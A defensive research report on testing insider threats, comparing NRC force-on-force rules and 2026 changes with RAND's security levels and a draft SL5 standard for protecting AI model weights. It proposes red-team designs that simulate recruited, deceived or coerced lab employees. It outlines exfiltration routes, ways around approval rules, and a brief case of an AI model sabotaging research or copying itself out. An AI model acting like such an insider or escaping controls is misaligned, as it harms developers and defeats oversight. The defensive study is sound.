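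The law gives some reason to expect that some exercises include an insider who actively helps the attackers. It requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and active insider help is part of that threat. Either some exercises include such help or the NRC considers it impracticable.

An exercise controller could easily simulate the effects of an insider's active help by announcing that a certain door is open or that an alarm has stopped working, and the guards would have to respond. But this would not test whether a colleague would have noticed the employee at the door. The accomplice clicker in the bank tests has the same limitation, because the employee who runs the file has permission to do so and no reason to look nervous.

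### What changed in 2026

The exercises are about to become less independent of the plants they test. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. In February 2026, NRC staff responded with *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*.

The staff proposed to let plant operators write the attack scenarios. The NRC would still choose the target sets, the attack routes and the parts of the design basis threat to include, and would have to approve the finished scenarios. A loss by the guards would no longer count as a violation in itself, because time-outs and other artificial features of an exercise can distort the outcome.

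The staff also told the commissioners about two changes to the simulated attacks. One is a limit on how many features of the design basis threat a single exercise can combine, based on a scoring system similar to one at the Department of Energy. The other is that exercises would no longer include some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through unattended openings in a security boundary, and inspectors would assess those in other ways.

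The paper never mentions insiders, but both changes could affect how exercises represent them. If inside help counts towards the cap, a scenario with an active insider will have less room for other things, such as extra vehicles or a second entry point. An employee's betrayal is at least as hard to simulate fairly as an unattended opening, so the argument for dropping unattended openings could also apply to insiders.

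The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the staff's proposals in April. The commissioners also went beyond them. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will take over leading the exercises by 2028, while the NRC observes. The NRC will keep its authority to review and approve scenarios, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

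The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that Congress required these inspections after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and meant them to be independent. An operator knows better than a visiting inspector which employees could do the most damage, so it could write a better insider scenario. But it also has a reason not to, since the scenario might expose a weakness that is expensive to fix. Even the NRC's staff listed concerns about independence among the drawbacks of their own, milder proposal.

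A second set of changes would affect how plants check their employees and how often guards take part in exercises. In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed ending repeat credit checks on people who already have access. It would also drop the supervisor's annual review for employees whose supervisors see them often enough to judge their behaviour. Each guard would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. The public comment period closed in July.

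The NRC argues that repeat credit checks have added little, and that updated criminal records and colleagues' observations reveal problems better. That may well be right. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), thinks the whole proposal is simply meant to save plant owners money. Force-on-force exercises can't settle this disagreement, because they don't test whether the checks on employees work.

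### Methods aimed at the employee

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each reactor operator to have an insider mitigation programme, which combines background checks, drug and alcohol testing, observation of behaviour, computer security and physical controls. These measures are a plant's main defence against an employee acting alone. NRC staff published a draft revision of the guide to these programmes in June 2026.

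The guide draws on *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Preventive measures keep unsuitable people out and limit what any one employee can do. Protective measures detect, delay and respond to an employee who acts anyway. The IAEA analyses insiders by their access, authority and knowledge, so an organisation can assess what the person in each job could do, whether that is an armed attack or something else.

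The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt theft, which happens all at once, from protracted theft, in which an employee removes small amounts over a long period. A force-on-force exercise resembles abrupt theft. It would be hard to adapt to protracted theft, because keeping two guard forces and a mock attack force on site for a year is impractical.

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, also uses force-on-force exercises, along with limited-scope performance tests that each check one skill, device or procedure. For example, a tester with a valid badge might try to carry a harmless sample past the detector at an exit, or hand a storekeeper a transfer form with a false signature. The airport tests described earlier worked similarly.

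Tests like these suit insider threats because they don't require staging an armed attack and are cheap enough to repeat. No plant could run 59 force-on-force exercises, but it could test an exit detector 59 times. If the detector catches the sample every time, the earlier formula puts its miss rate below 5%, provided the trials are independent and the sample is typical of what a thief would carry.

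The drawback of testing controls separately is that an insider can choose which ones to face. A site might pass tests of its exit detector, paperwork and cameras, and still lose material to someone who knows that the detector is off for maintenance on Thursdays. To find that gap, a tester would have to know the site as an employee does and plan a whole theft.

### A formula built for intruders

Security engineers usually estimate how well a site can resist an attack by multiplying two probabilities:

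P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means the guards reach the attackers before they finish, and neutralisation means the guards then defeat them. An alarm helps with interruption only if it sounds while the attackers still need more time to finish than the guards need to reach them.

Suppose attackers cross a fence whose alarm detects 90% of intruders. They need another eight minutes to reach and destroy their target. After two minutes they come to a locked door, whose alarm detects 50% of break-ins. Breaking it down takes four minutes, and the rest of the attack takes two. The guards need five minutes to arrive, so either alarm gives them enough time. The chance that at least one alarm detects the attackers is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5), or 95%. If the guards win 80% of the fights they reach in time, the site's effectiveness is 76%.

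The table shows how different insiders would change this invented example.

| Attackers | What the insider changes | Interruption | Neutralisation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders alone | Nothing | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Outsiders with a passive insider | Tells them about a similar door whose alarm detects only 20% of break-ins | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| Outsiders with an active insider | Disables the fence alarm | 50% | 80% | 40% |
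| Outsiders with an active insider | Opens the door, which saves them four minutes | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| An employee alone | Passes the fence and door with a badge, so neither alarm sounds | 0% | Unclear | 0% |

In this example, opening one door does more damage than disabling the better alarm. The fence alarm still works, but it now sounds four minutes before the attackers finish, and the guards need five minutes to respond. Timings vary in real attacks, so the guards' chance of arriving in time would fall less abruptly. A passive insider could also do more harm than this by revealing a route with no alarms. But the formula works reasonably well for all four attacks by outsiders, as long as someone works out what the insider changes.

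The method is poorly suited to an employee acting alone. A search at the exit or a suspicious colleague might still catch the employee, but the result of 0% implies that they are certain to succeed. Neutralisation means little here, because armed guards could easily stop an unarmed engineer if they knew there was a reason to.

The formula also assumes one continuous, timed attack, but an employee can stop when someone asks a question, go back to work and try again next month. If an employee removes material in 50 small thefts at random times, each with a 5% chance of detection, the chance that the site detects at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An employee who knows when the checks happen can avoid them, which might reduce that chance to nearly zero. To estimate it, the site needs to know how much its employees know, which neither factor in the formula measures.

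### From guards to computers

The most useful idea to borrow is a written standard for how much inside help to assume. A company could decide before a test that the attackers have one employee who answers questions and another who will run a file once. Its managers would find it harder to complain afterwards that the testers knew too much. The NRC's categories also fit the leg-ups in bank tests. System details represent the help of a passive insider, while a planted device or an accomplice who clicks on what the testers send represents the help of an active one. The bank rules are more open than the nuclear ones because they state publicly when someone inside may act on the attackers' behalf.

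Such a standard also needs to state what it leaves out. Kirkham and Kuperman note that the design basis threat covers only what operators themselves must defend against, and that the government may believe the real threat is greater. A 1967 rule exempts nuclear plants from designing defences specifically against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including foreign governments. The NRC says the rule was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could carry out. If a company's main worry is that foreign spies will recruit its staff, copying that exemption would exclude the threat it most needs to test.

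The idea of interruption applies partly to penetration testing, since defenders have to stop a data transfer before it finishes. In CISA's test from November 2024, the defenders failed by this measure because they reacted hours after the fake data had left the network. But network defenders can disable an account without travelling anywhere or overpowering anyone.

Some artificial features of the nuclear exercises, such as calling time-outs and pretending to be shot, are unnecessary on a computer network. A tester playing an employee can copy a decoy file using an employee's real permissions, and the monitoring software will record it as it would a theft. The NRC no longer acts out certain tactics because they are too hard to simulate, but that is a weaker reason to leave an active insider out of a digital test.

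If uranium is stolen from a nuclear site, a later inventory can reveal that it is missing even if every alarm failed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the only evidence of a digital theft may be in records made while it was happening. A penetration test therefore has to check whether those records exist and whether anybody reads them.

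## What do threat models for model-weight theft say about insiders, and what tests do they ask for?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), written for companies that train the most capable models, includes a scale of attackers that is the closest thing AI developers have to the NRC's design basis threat. The report focuses on weights because anyone who steals them needs little more than computing power to use the model without restrictions.

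RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND says the levels are guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, but only two were specialists in insider threats. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but their views varied widely on how feasible it is to recruit or place one. The insider parts of the scale are therefore informed judgement, and the experts agreed less about them than about the parts on ordinary hacking.

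### How an adversary gets an insider

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, and classes five as human intelligence. In the simplest, the adversary pays or persuades an employee. RAND's examples come mostly from government. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied for money.

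The second route is extortion. A state can jail people or threaten their families, but RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where somebody lives. An adversary can also create leverage by asking an employee for a small favour, such as copying one file, then revealing that this was a serious offence and threatening to report the employee unless the help continues.

Third, an adversary can train people before they apply for a job. This is expensive but gives more reliable access. Many employers look for similar things in a candidate, so an intelligence service may already have a suitable agent when it decides to target an AI company.

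The last two routes are an investor pushing for a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, and executives selling access themselves. A penetration test is poorly suited to finding either, because the people who must approve the test could be involved. At SL4, RAND recommends telling employees how to report suspicions outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is implicated.

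An employee who helps an adversary may not know whom they are helping. RAND says the adversary can pretend to be anyone and choose a story to suit the employee, so it can recruit people who would refuse to betray their employer to a foreign power. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might hear from a supposed campaigner for transparency, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might hear about a plan to slow it down. A bribe can look like a fee for trying out a new product. If the employee reports the approach, they will name the wrong organisation.

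An employee who believes a false story might behave more like the benign group in MITRE's 2021 experiment, who thought they were helping a customer, and make little effort to hide. Tests designed to detect the behavior of a knowing thief might therefore miss that employee.

### The same employee at different levels

SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 without having any specific defence against a dishonest employee.

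Insiders first appear at SL3, alongside criminal hacking groups and industrial spies. RAND groups these attackers because defending against each takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, reprints the definitions. The outside attackers at SL3 are roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The insider has far less money and expertise but much better access, like that of a senior member of the research team.

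An employee working for a foreign intelligence service belongs higher on RAND's scale. At SL4, the attackers are equivalent to 100 people, including some human intelligence professionals, with a year and up to $10 million. At SL5, they are equivalent to 1,000 people with years and up to $1 billion. RAND's classes are cumulative, so attackers at both levels can do everything weaker ones can, including use an insider.

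SL3 is meant to stop a researcher who is angry about a missed promotion and tries to copy an AI company's model weights without outside help. It is not necessarily meant to stop a researcher who takes instructions from a foreign intelligence service, which supplies software flaws that nobody else knows about and advises her on how to avoid detection. A company that has reached SL3 can truthfully say that this level covers "insider threats", but a reader could easily assume that the phrase includes someone recruited by a foreign state.

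### What the testers get

RAND's requirements are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has to run the tests from SL1 to SL3. The table lists the main tests.

| Level | Tests added at this level | What they could show about an insider |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Internal reviews | Little |
| SL2 | A penetration test by an accredited outside firm before the company considers the system secure; mock phishing of staff | Whether an outsider can deceive an employee |
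| SL3 | An attack by an elite outside team with employee credentials, design documents and code; tests of physical security | What someone with an employee's access could do |
| SL4 | An attempt to get data out that starts at the server holding the weights; software that keeps trying to escape from that server's network; occasional integrity tests of staff | Whether someone who can already reach the weights could remove them |
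| SL5 | A search for serious flaws that nobody has found yet | Nothing new, though the earlier tests still apply |

The SL3 test is the first to include insiders. RAND wants an extremely capable outside team with enough money for complicated attacks. The company gives the team employee credentials, explicitly to test insider threats, and lets it read the system's design and code. The team also gets any other access or information it requests, as long as this lets it test a different part of the system. It has to focus especially on the interface through which people use the weights and on the system that checks their identity.

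This is much more generous than Norges Bank's rules for bank tests, because RAND mainly wants the testers to find vulnerabilities, not to imitate one particular adversary. RAND calls the exercise red-teaming, but it is closer to a penetration test because RAND does not ask the company to keep it secret from the defenders.

RAND doesn't specify whose credentials the team should receive, how much time it should have or how often the company should repeat the test. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may use the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Giving the testers a recruiter's or an accountant's login would satisfy RAND's wording, but the company would learn more by giving them the access of one of those 20 people.

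The testers may also know more than any single employee. Few people have read all the code for a large system, and those who have may not have permission to access the weights. It is reassuring about the technical defences if a team with this much knowledge fails, but if it succeeds, the company still has to work out which employees could have done the same. The team also lacks the advantages employees have beyond their system access, such as the trust of colleagues.

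RAND also suggests honeypots at SL3. A honeypot is a trap, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, that alerts the security team if anyone opens it. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. They seem better suited to catching an intruder who is searching the network than a researcher who uses the real weights every day. A test that gave the testers a researcher's knowledge could check this.

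### Testing one layer at a time

A company at SL3 needs two independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they break one, RAND counts that as a failure of the whole system.

Testing each layer separately takes the assumed-breach test further, because the testers assume that every other layer has already failed. Suppose each of two layers has a 10% chance of failing against an attacker. If the failures are independent, testers who have to beat both layers will succeed in about one of every 100 attempts. If they test the layers separately, they will break each one in about one of every ten attempts, so the company will discover a weakness much sooner.

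The layers also have to be independent, so that no one employee can switch off more than one. With four independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, an attacker would get through all of them once in 10,000 attempts. But if one administrator can switch off two of the layers, an adversary who recruits that person has to get through only the other two, and the chance rises to one in 100. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because every layer might be strong on its own. To find the problem, the company would have to give testers a real administrator's permissions and see how many layers they can switch off.

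Other RAND measures should make such an administrator rarer. At SL3, at least two people have to approve changes to sensitive code, and copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. At SL4, changes to the weight interface also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that more people have a chance to see them.

### Starting at the server

At SL4, a team starts at the server or secure environment that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out, so the test covers only the "out" stage of an attack. This is a reasonable way to imitate both a trusted employee who already works with the weights and an intruder who has beaten every other defence.

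The company also places software next to the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. RAND says some people call this blue-dye testing. Its main advantage is that it runs continuously, so it can reveal a security hole that opens when someone changes a setting after the human testers leave. But the software can only try methods its authors thought of, and it can't test whether someone could walk out with a hard drive. RAND relies on separate physical security tests for that.

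An outside red team at SL4 must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. That experience would help the team imitate an insider whom such a service has recruited and is advising, but the requirement doesn't mean the team will try to recruit anyone.

At SL3, RAND has employees trained to recognise when someone is approaching them on behalf of an adversary. RAND would prefer the security team to stage attacks as well, to see whether employees report them. It doesn't say whether these should include a fake recruitment attempt or only something like phishing. A fake recruitment attempt would be the only test in the scale of how employees respond to a recruiter.

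The occasional integrity tests at SL4 are also vague. Employers use the term for anything from a questionnaire about honesty to a staged temptation, and RAND doesn't specify which kind to use. It says at least some kinds deter misconduct, but admits that nobody knows how well the various kinds predict behaviour, so a good result isn't strong evidence that a company has no dishonest employees.

RAND puts more weight on colleagues noticing warning signs. It cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of removing data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure probably overstates how often colleagues notice, since a thief who worries colleagues is more likely to be prosecuted. It is still a good reason to train people to report such behaviour, and none of the technical tests measures whether they would.

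### Ideas are easier to steal than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for improving AI systems. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few servers, but an insight may be a few lines of code or something a researcher mentions over dinner. An insider can therefore take it out of the building without taking any data.

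The list has 44 attack routes, including seven that go through people. It keeps bribery, extortion and placed candidates from the earlier list. The additions include seduction, former employees and elicitation, in which an adversary steers a friendly conversation so that an employee reveals sensitive information without noticing. Conferences suit elicitation well because researchers are used to discussing their work and may not know exactly which details are secret.

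Twenty experts rated human intelligence as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Ten of them contributed at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible, and the researchers converted the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought the route was feasible, not that an attacker who tried it would usually succeed.

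The rating also covers more than recruitment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of routes open to the weakest attackers include former employees, social engineering and exposed passwords, which work because the defenders made a mistake. The examples do not include bribery or extortion. In 2024, RAND imagined a criminal offering an employee $1,000, which is the most an amateur at the bottom of the scale can spend in total.

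Still, the rating seems inconsistent with how RAND built its levels. In 2024, RAND put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks. If amateurs can exploit people, defences against that belong at level 1. The 2026 report partly addresses this by adding confidentiality agreements at level 1, and security training, proper exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers at level 2. But it doesn't include screening new employees and monitoring their behaviour until level 3. A company that stops at level 2 would lack much of the protection against the kind of threat that worried the experts most.

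At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for data loss prevention and for software that learns each user's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Neither helped in MITRE's experiments, though anomaly detectors did better against scripted insiders. A simulated-insider test would be a good way for a company to find out whether its own software works.

The main defence against a planted employee comes at level 4, where the company divides its secrets into compartments with separate encryption keys so that one person can reach only one area of research. Independent assessors then test every compartment for misconfigured settings, forgotten access routes and working habits that let people cross between compartments. The company must fix what they find, and the assessors check the fixes. This is a good insider test because it allows for the possibility that the adversary may already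 have someone inside one compartment, and it measures how much more that person could get.

AI tools can undermine the compartments. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show a developer something from a project the developer isn't allowed to see. If testers receive an employee's account but not the assistant that comes with it, they could miss this route.

Other measures at level 4 might expose an insider without a test. Employees in powerful roles have to take holidays, so that whoever covers for them may notice something odd. The company can also give people slightly different versions of a secret document and watch for one version to appear elsewhere. The document method works only if the stolen copy comes to light, and a foreign laboratory has no reason to publish it.

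At level 5, the report suggests government security clearances, travel restrictions and possibly on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that level 4 already limits employees' personal lives and that planted employees are hard to detect even then. They don't judge whether the level 5 measures are worthwhile for any particular company.

### The SL5 draft

RAND said in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its short statement of aims, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists insider security alongside cyber, physical and supply chain security.

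Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to the weights and the systems that protect them. People at the highest level are custodians of the weights. When two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one of them must be a custodian, and nobody may be alone in the secure areas.

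All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's SL3 calls for more frequent screening, with extensive checks every six months for anyone with access to the weights. The draft also requires continuous monitoring, which is most intensive for the custodians and may partly make up for the less frequent screening.

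The draft's rules on insider threats, personnel and access do not require an insider test, such as having someone play a dishonest custodian, attack with an employee's credentials or check whether the second person in a pair would stop the first. The draft also has no chapter on security assessment, where the NIST catalogue it builds on puts penetration testing.

A fair explanation is that Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specially designed chips, whereas a company can arrange a red team much faster. They say that SL5 will also need many controls from existing high-security standards, and they leave the details of vetting and monitoring to a separate document. Either those standards or that document could add insider tests. SL5 on RAND's scale also includes all the tests from SL3 and SL4, so a company that followed both RAND and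 Thiergart and colleagues would have to run them.

Leaving this omission in the finished standard would be a mistake, because the draft depends so heavily on people. It requires companies to test the security features of a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The two-person rule is just as important, but it fails if the second person approves whatever a trusted colleague asks for, and a company can't find out whether that happens by reading its own rules.

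Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting has limits and that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. RAND likewise suggests support from counterintelligence agencies at SL4. This help would mainly be for checking and protecting employees. An agency that knows how foreign services recruit people could also run an insider test or help design one, but neither document requires this.

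The draft also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. It proposes no measures specific to this threat, but says many of the defences against foreign states should help. RAND's blue-dye software already resembles a test for this threat, since it starts beside the weights and tries to escape.

### From a scale to a commitment

AI companies' voluntary safety policies often tie their requirements, including those for security, to the risks a model poses. RAND cited two examples from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It found that such policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

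A company's promise to keep out a certain kind of attacker is weaker if the company doesn't say how it will check its defenses. Of two companies that promise protection against insiders, one might give an outside team a researcher's access for three months while the other reviews its policies at a meeting. To compare them, an outsider would need to know whose access the testers had, how many layers of defense they attacked, and whether they got any data out.

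Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former chief from Google DeepMind, among others, for their help with the SL5 draft. They add that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The list is therefore not evidence that any of these companies will adopt the draft or already runs insider tests.

The agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 draft, one from RAND on an "SL3 Standard" and one on a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. An SL3 standard could matter more for insider tests than the SL5 draft does, because SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND asks for them. It could also settle questions that RAND left open in 2024, such as whose credentials the testers should use.

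### Thefts and leaks so far

Public cases show only part of how insiders steal from AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an indictment that the US Department of Justice announced in February 2025. Prosecutors alleged that a Chinese national uploaded proprietary technical information from his employer, a major American technology company, and left to start a technology company of his own.

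Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the case to illustrate the risk from former employees, but the engineer allegedly uploaded the files while still an insider. A simulated-insider test could reproduce that step with decoy documents. It could not show what the engineer remembered after leaving, which may be more valuable than the files when it comes to algorithmic insights.

RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and Mistral. RAND does not attribute either leak to a spy, so the cases show that weights can leak but provide little evidence about recruited employees.

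RAND's examples of recruited and planted insiders come mainly from governments and the military, with a few from industry, such as a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. AI companies may still have such insiders, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but it means outsiders can't use the public record to estimate how often such recruitment happens or to check whether RAND's picture of an insider matches real ones.

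## How could a test stand in for a recruited or coerced lab employee?

None of the rules for banks, nuclear plants and AI developers discussed so far sets out a complete test that simulates an employee whom an adversary has recruited or threatened, but an AI company could assemble one from existing parts. Bank tests have a control team and conditions for granting testers help. Nuclear regulation specifies in advance how much inside help the attackers have. RAND's contributions are testers with employee credentials and a suggested limit on how much data each researcher can take off the server that holds the weights. How these parts fit together is this report's inference, as are the comparison of possible testers, the handling of coercion and the pass mark.

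### What a test can observe

Theft by a recruited employee has three stages. An adversary approaches the employee and gets their help, the employee uses their legitimate access to steal, and the company either detects the theft and responds or fails to.

A test has to assume most of the first stage. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, defines a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". A tester with the company's permission betrays nobody, so the test has to assume that the insider has already decided to betray the company, much as an assumed-breach test assumes that an attacker has already broken in.

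The company can still observe whether employees report a recruiter's approach. According to RAND, recruiters often start with an enticing business or academic proposal, made under a false identity at a conference or online. The security team could send a few employees a harmless imitation, such as a consultant offering a fee for an hour's conversation about how the company stores its models, then measure how many report it and how quickly. The consultant should not go on to offer money for files, because that would test the employee's honesty, which is much harder to justify.

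The second stage is the easiest to observe. A tester with a real employee's permissions can show what that employee could take and how many approvals they would need. The company still has to make assumptions about how patient a real thief would be and how much risk they would accept.

For the third stage, the company should record when the first alert appeared, when somebody read it, when they connected it to a particular person and when that person lost access. If the company recorded only when the alert appeared, it could mistake an unread alert for a success. The test can't show whether guilt or fear would have exposed a real thief.

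### Four possible stand-ins

| Stand-in | What it captures | What it misses | Cost in staff trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester with a copy of an employee's account | What the job's permissions allow | The employee's knowledge, history and relationships | Low |
| A tester hired through normal onboarding | Screening, onboarding and how quickly a newcomer gains access | Trust built up over years | High |
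| A volunteer employee guided by the red team | Real knowledge, habits, colleagues and excuses | The decision to betray, and the fear of prison | Medium to high |
| An employee who performs one physical task | Door, search and device controls | Everything before and after the task | Low to medium |

The trust ratings are a judgement based on how many colleagues each test deceives and for how long.

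The lab can give the tester a new account with the same permissions as a particular researcher's. This is the cheapest option and probably finds most of the technical weaknesses. The researcher can also spend a day teaching the tester some of what people in that job know. But the account has no past activity for the defenders to compare with, and the tester has no relationships with colleagues that would help in asking for favours.

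Getting a tester hired as an employee suits a different threat, the planted candidate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes people getting remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some of these schemes use "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employers' laptops running while the workers log in from elsewhere. A tester who applied the same way would show whether the company's checks catch such applicants. But it could take a newcomer months to get near the weights, and by then colleagues would have trained them and perhaps made friends with them. The company can avoid much of that by ending the exercise when the tester receives a laptop and an account, and using a copied account to test the rest.

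An employee who volunteers is the closest match for a recruited one. She already has access, can explain what she is doing and knows whom to ask. The red team plays the intelligence service directing her and supplies tools and advice from outside. A government team could do this well. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund regular red team exercises at leading AI companies, with insider access as one of the ways in. The proposal concerns tampering with models rather than stealing them, but the same team could direct a volunteer in a simulated theft.

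The main drawback is that the company would be teaching an employee how to steal from it. The red team should therefore keep control of the tools, and the volunteer should copy a decoy file of random numbers instead of real weights. The company should also fix any weakness she finds before she returns to normal work. Volunteers may also differ from the people an adversary would choose. Someone who offers to help the security team is probably more confident and less resentful than a real recruit.

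The fourth stand-in does one task, such as carrying a drive past a search or plugging in a device, as in the bank tests. Real thieves use such narrow roles too. RAND cites an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds from Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, in which attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keyloggers to record what people typed. A single task is easy to repeat, so the company can try it at different doors and on different shifts.

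It makes sense to test with the copied account first, fix the weaknesses found, and then use a volunteer. A volunteer's cover is hard to reuse once colleagues know about it, so the company shouldn't use it up on a weakness that a stranger could have found.

### Willing, deceived and coerced employees

The tester's behaviour should depend on why the employee is helping. A willing recruit knows the theft is a crime and hides it, so a tester playing one should spread the work over weeks, keep to normal hours and prepare an innocent explanation for anything unusual.

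Employees who are tricked into helping an attacker have little reason to hide what they are doing. INSA, a US association of intelligence and national security professionals, calls them "unwitting employees". A volunteer playing this part should work openly and tell anyone who asks that she is doing a favour for a supplier.

The company could also deceive an employee who doesn't know about the test, which is more realistic but harder on the employee. RAND warns that attackers might disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to repair it, will connect a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated. The control team could stage a harmless fault and have a supposed supplier suggest connecting such a device to the engineer on duty. The company should report the result without naming the engineer, since the purpose is to find out whether staff keep the system isolated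 in an emergency.

Coercion is the hardest of the three to imitate. Norges Bank's guidance on leg-ups links to an xkcd comic in which criminals plan to get past a laptop's encryption by hitting its owner with a wrench until he tells them the password. None of the bank's sample leg-ups simulates a threat of violence, and testers can't make a real one.

Testers can reproduce some of the effects of coercion. A member of the red team could play the extortionist and give a volunteer two days to deliver something. That deadline changes what the extortionist would ask for. If the volunteer can take only 1 GB a month off the server, she can't deliver the model's weights in two days, but she could approve a code change, lend out her badge or name a colleague with better access. A test of coercion should therefore focus more on approvals and physical access than on slow copying.

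An employee under threat may also try to get help without the extortionist noticing. The company could give staff a duress password, which logs them in normally but silently alerts the security team, or agree with them on a phrase to say to a manager. In the exercise, the volunteer would use one of these signals or deliberately make a mistake that a colleague should question. This would test whether the signal reaches anyone, but not whether a terrified person would remember to use it.

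How the security team responds matters as much as whether it detects the employee's actions. If the team immediately locks the account, the extortionist may conclude that the employee has told someone. It might be better to stall and blame a technical fault while someone contacts the employee safely. The tester playing the extortionist can report what revealed that the company knew.

### Which job to imitate

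A researcher may have permission to run code on the weights and will know which model is worth stealing. She may also get around controls that look safe. For example, RAND describes a function that returns a single weight by its position, which someone could run repeatedly to copy them all. The tester should have the same AI tools as the researcher, since *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a company's internal models can increase the harm a malicious insider does.

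An infrastructure engineer may be less interested in the model but have more control over where it goes. Testers should check whether she can raise the output limit, or add a destination when the company copies the weights to a new data centre. In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer too large for the limited connection travels on encrypted physical media, so a test at SL5 should include the people who handle the media.

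RAND wants most employees not to know which honeypots are in use, but the security staff who run them have to know. It also wants the security team to grow from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100 at SL4, which could increase the number of people who know. A tester playing a security analyst should try to close an alert about their own activity. The control team for that test needs to come from outside the analyst's part of the company, or it may include the people under test.

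Contractors should have the least access. At SL3, RAND bars outside services from the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues require a custodian of the weights to escort suppliers at all times in secure areas. A test can check whether staff follow these rules on a busy day, for example when the escort gets a phone call.

Seniority is a poor guide to which of these people to imitate. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, according to a Chinese news source cited by Reuters. Although the case involved sabotage rather than theft, it suggests that junior staff can have powerful access. If a company can test only one job, the infrastructure engineer is a good choice, because the engineer may be able to change the limits that stop a researcher.

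### One insider or several

If a sensitive action needs two people's approval, one insider should be unable to complete it, but two may succeed. The number of insiders in the scenario can therefore determine the result before the test begins, so the control team should choose that number openly and record it.

A test with one insider checks whether an honest colleague reviews changes carefully. The volunteer asks the colleague to approve a change that a careful reader would reject, and the company learns whether the colleague reads it. Asking several colleagues would show more than asking one, though they may start to discuss the requests.

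With two insiders, the test assumes that they have beaten the approval rule and examines the remaining defenses. How realistic that assumption is depends on who picks the approver. Suppose 20 engineers can approve changes to the code that protects the weights, and an adversary has recruited two of them. If one can send the request directly to the other, they will succeed every time. If the system picks an approver at random from the other 19, the request reaches the accomplice about 5% of the time. A third recruit raises that to about 11%. The NIST rule that Thiergart and colleagues build on similarly suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

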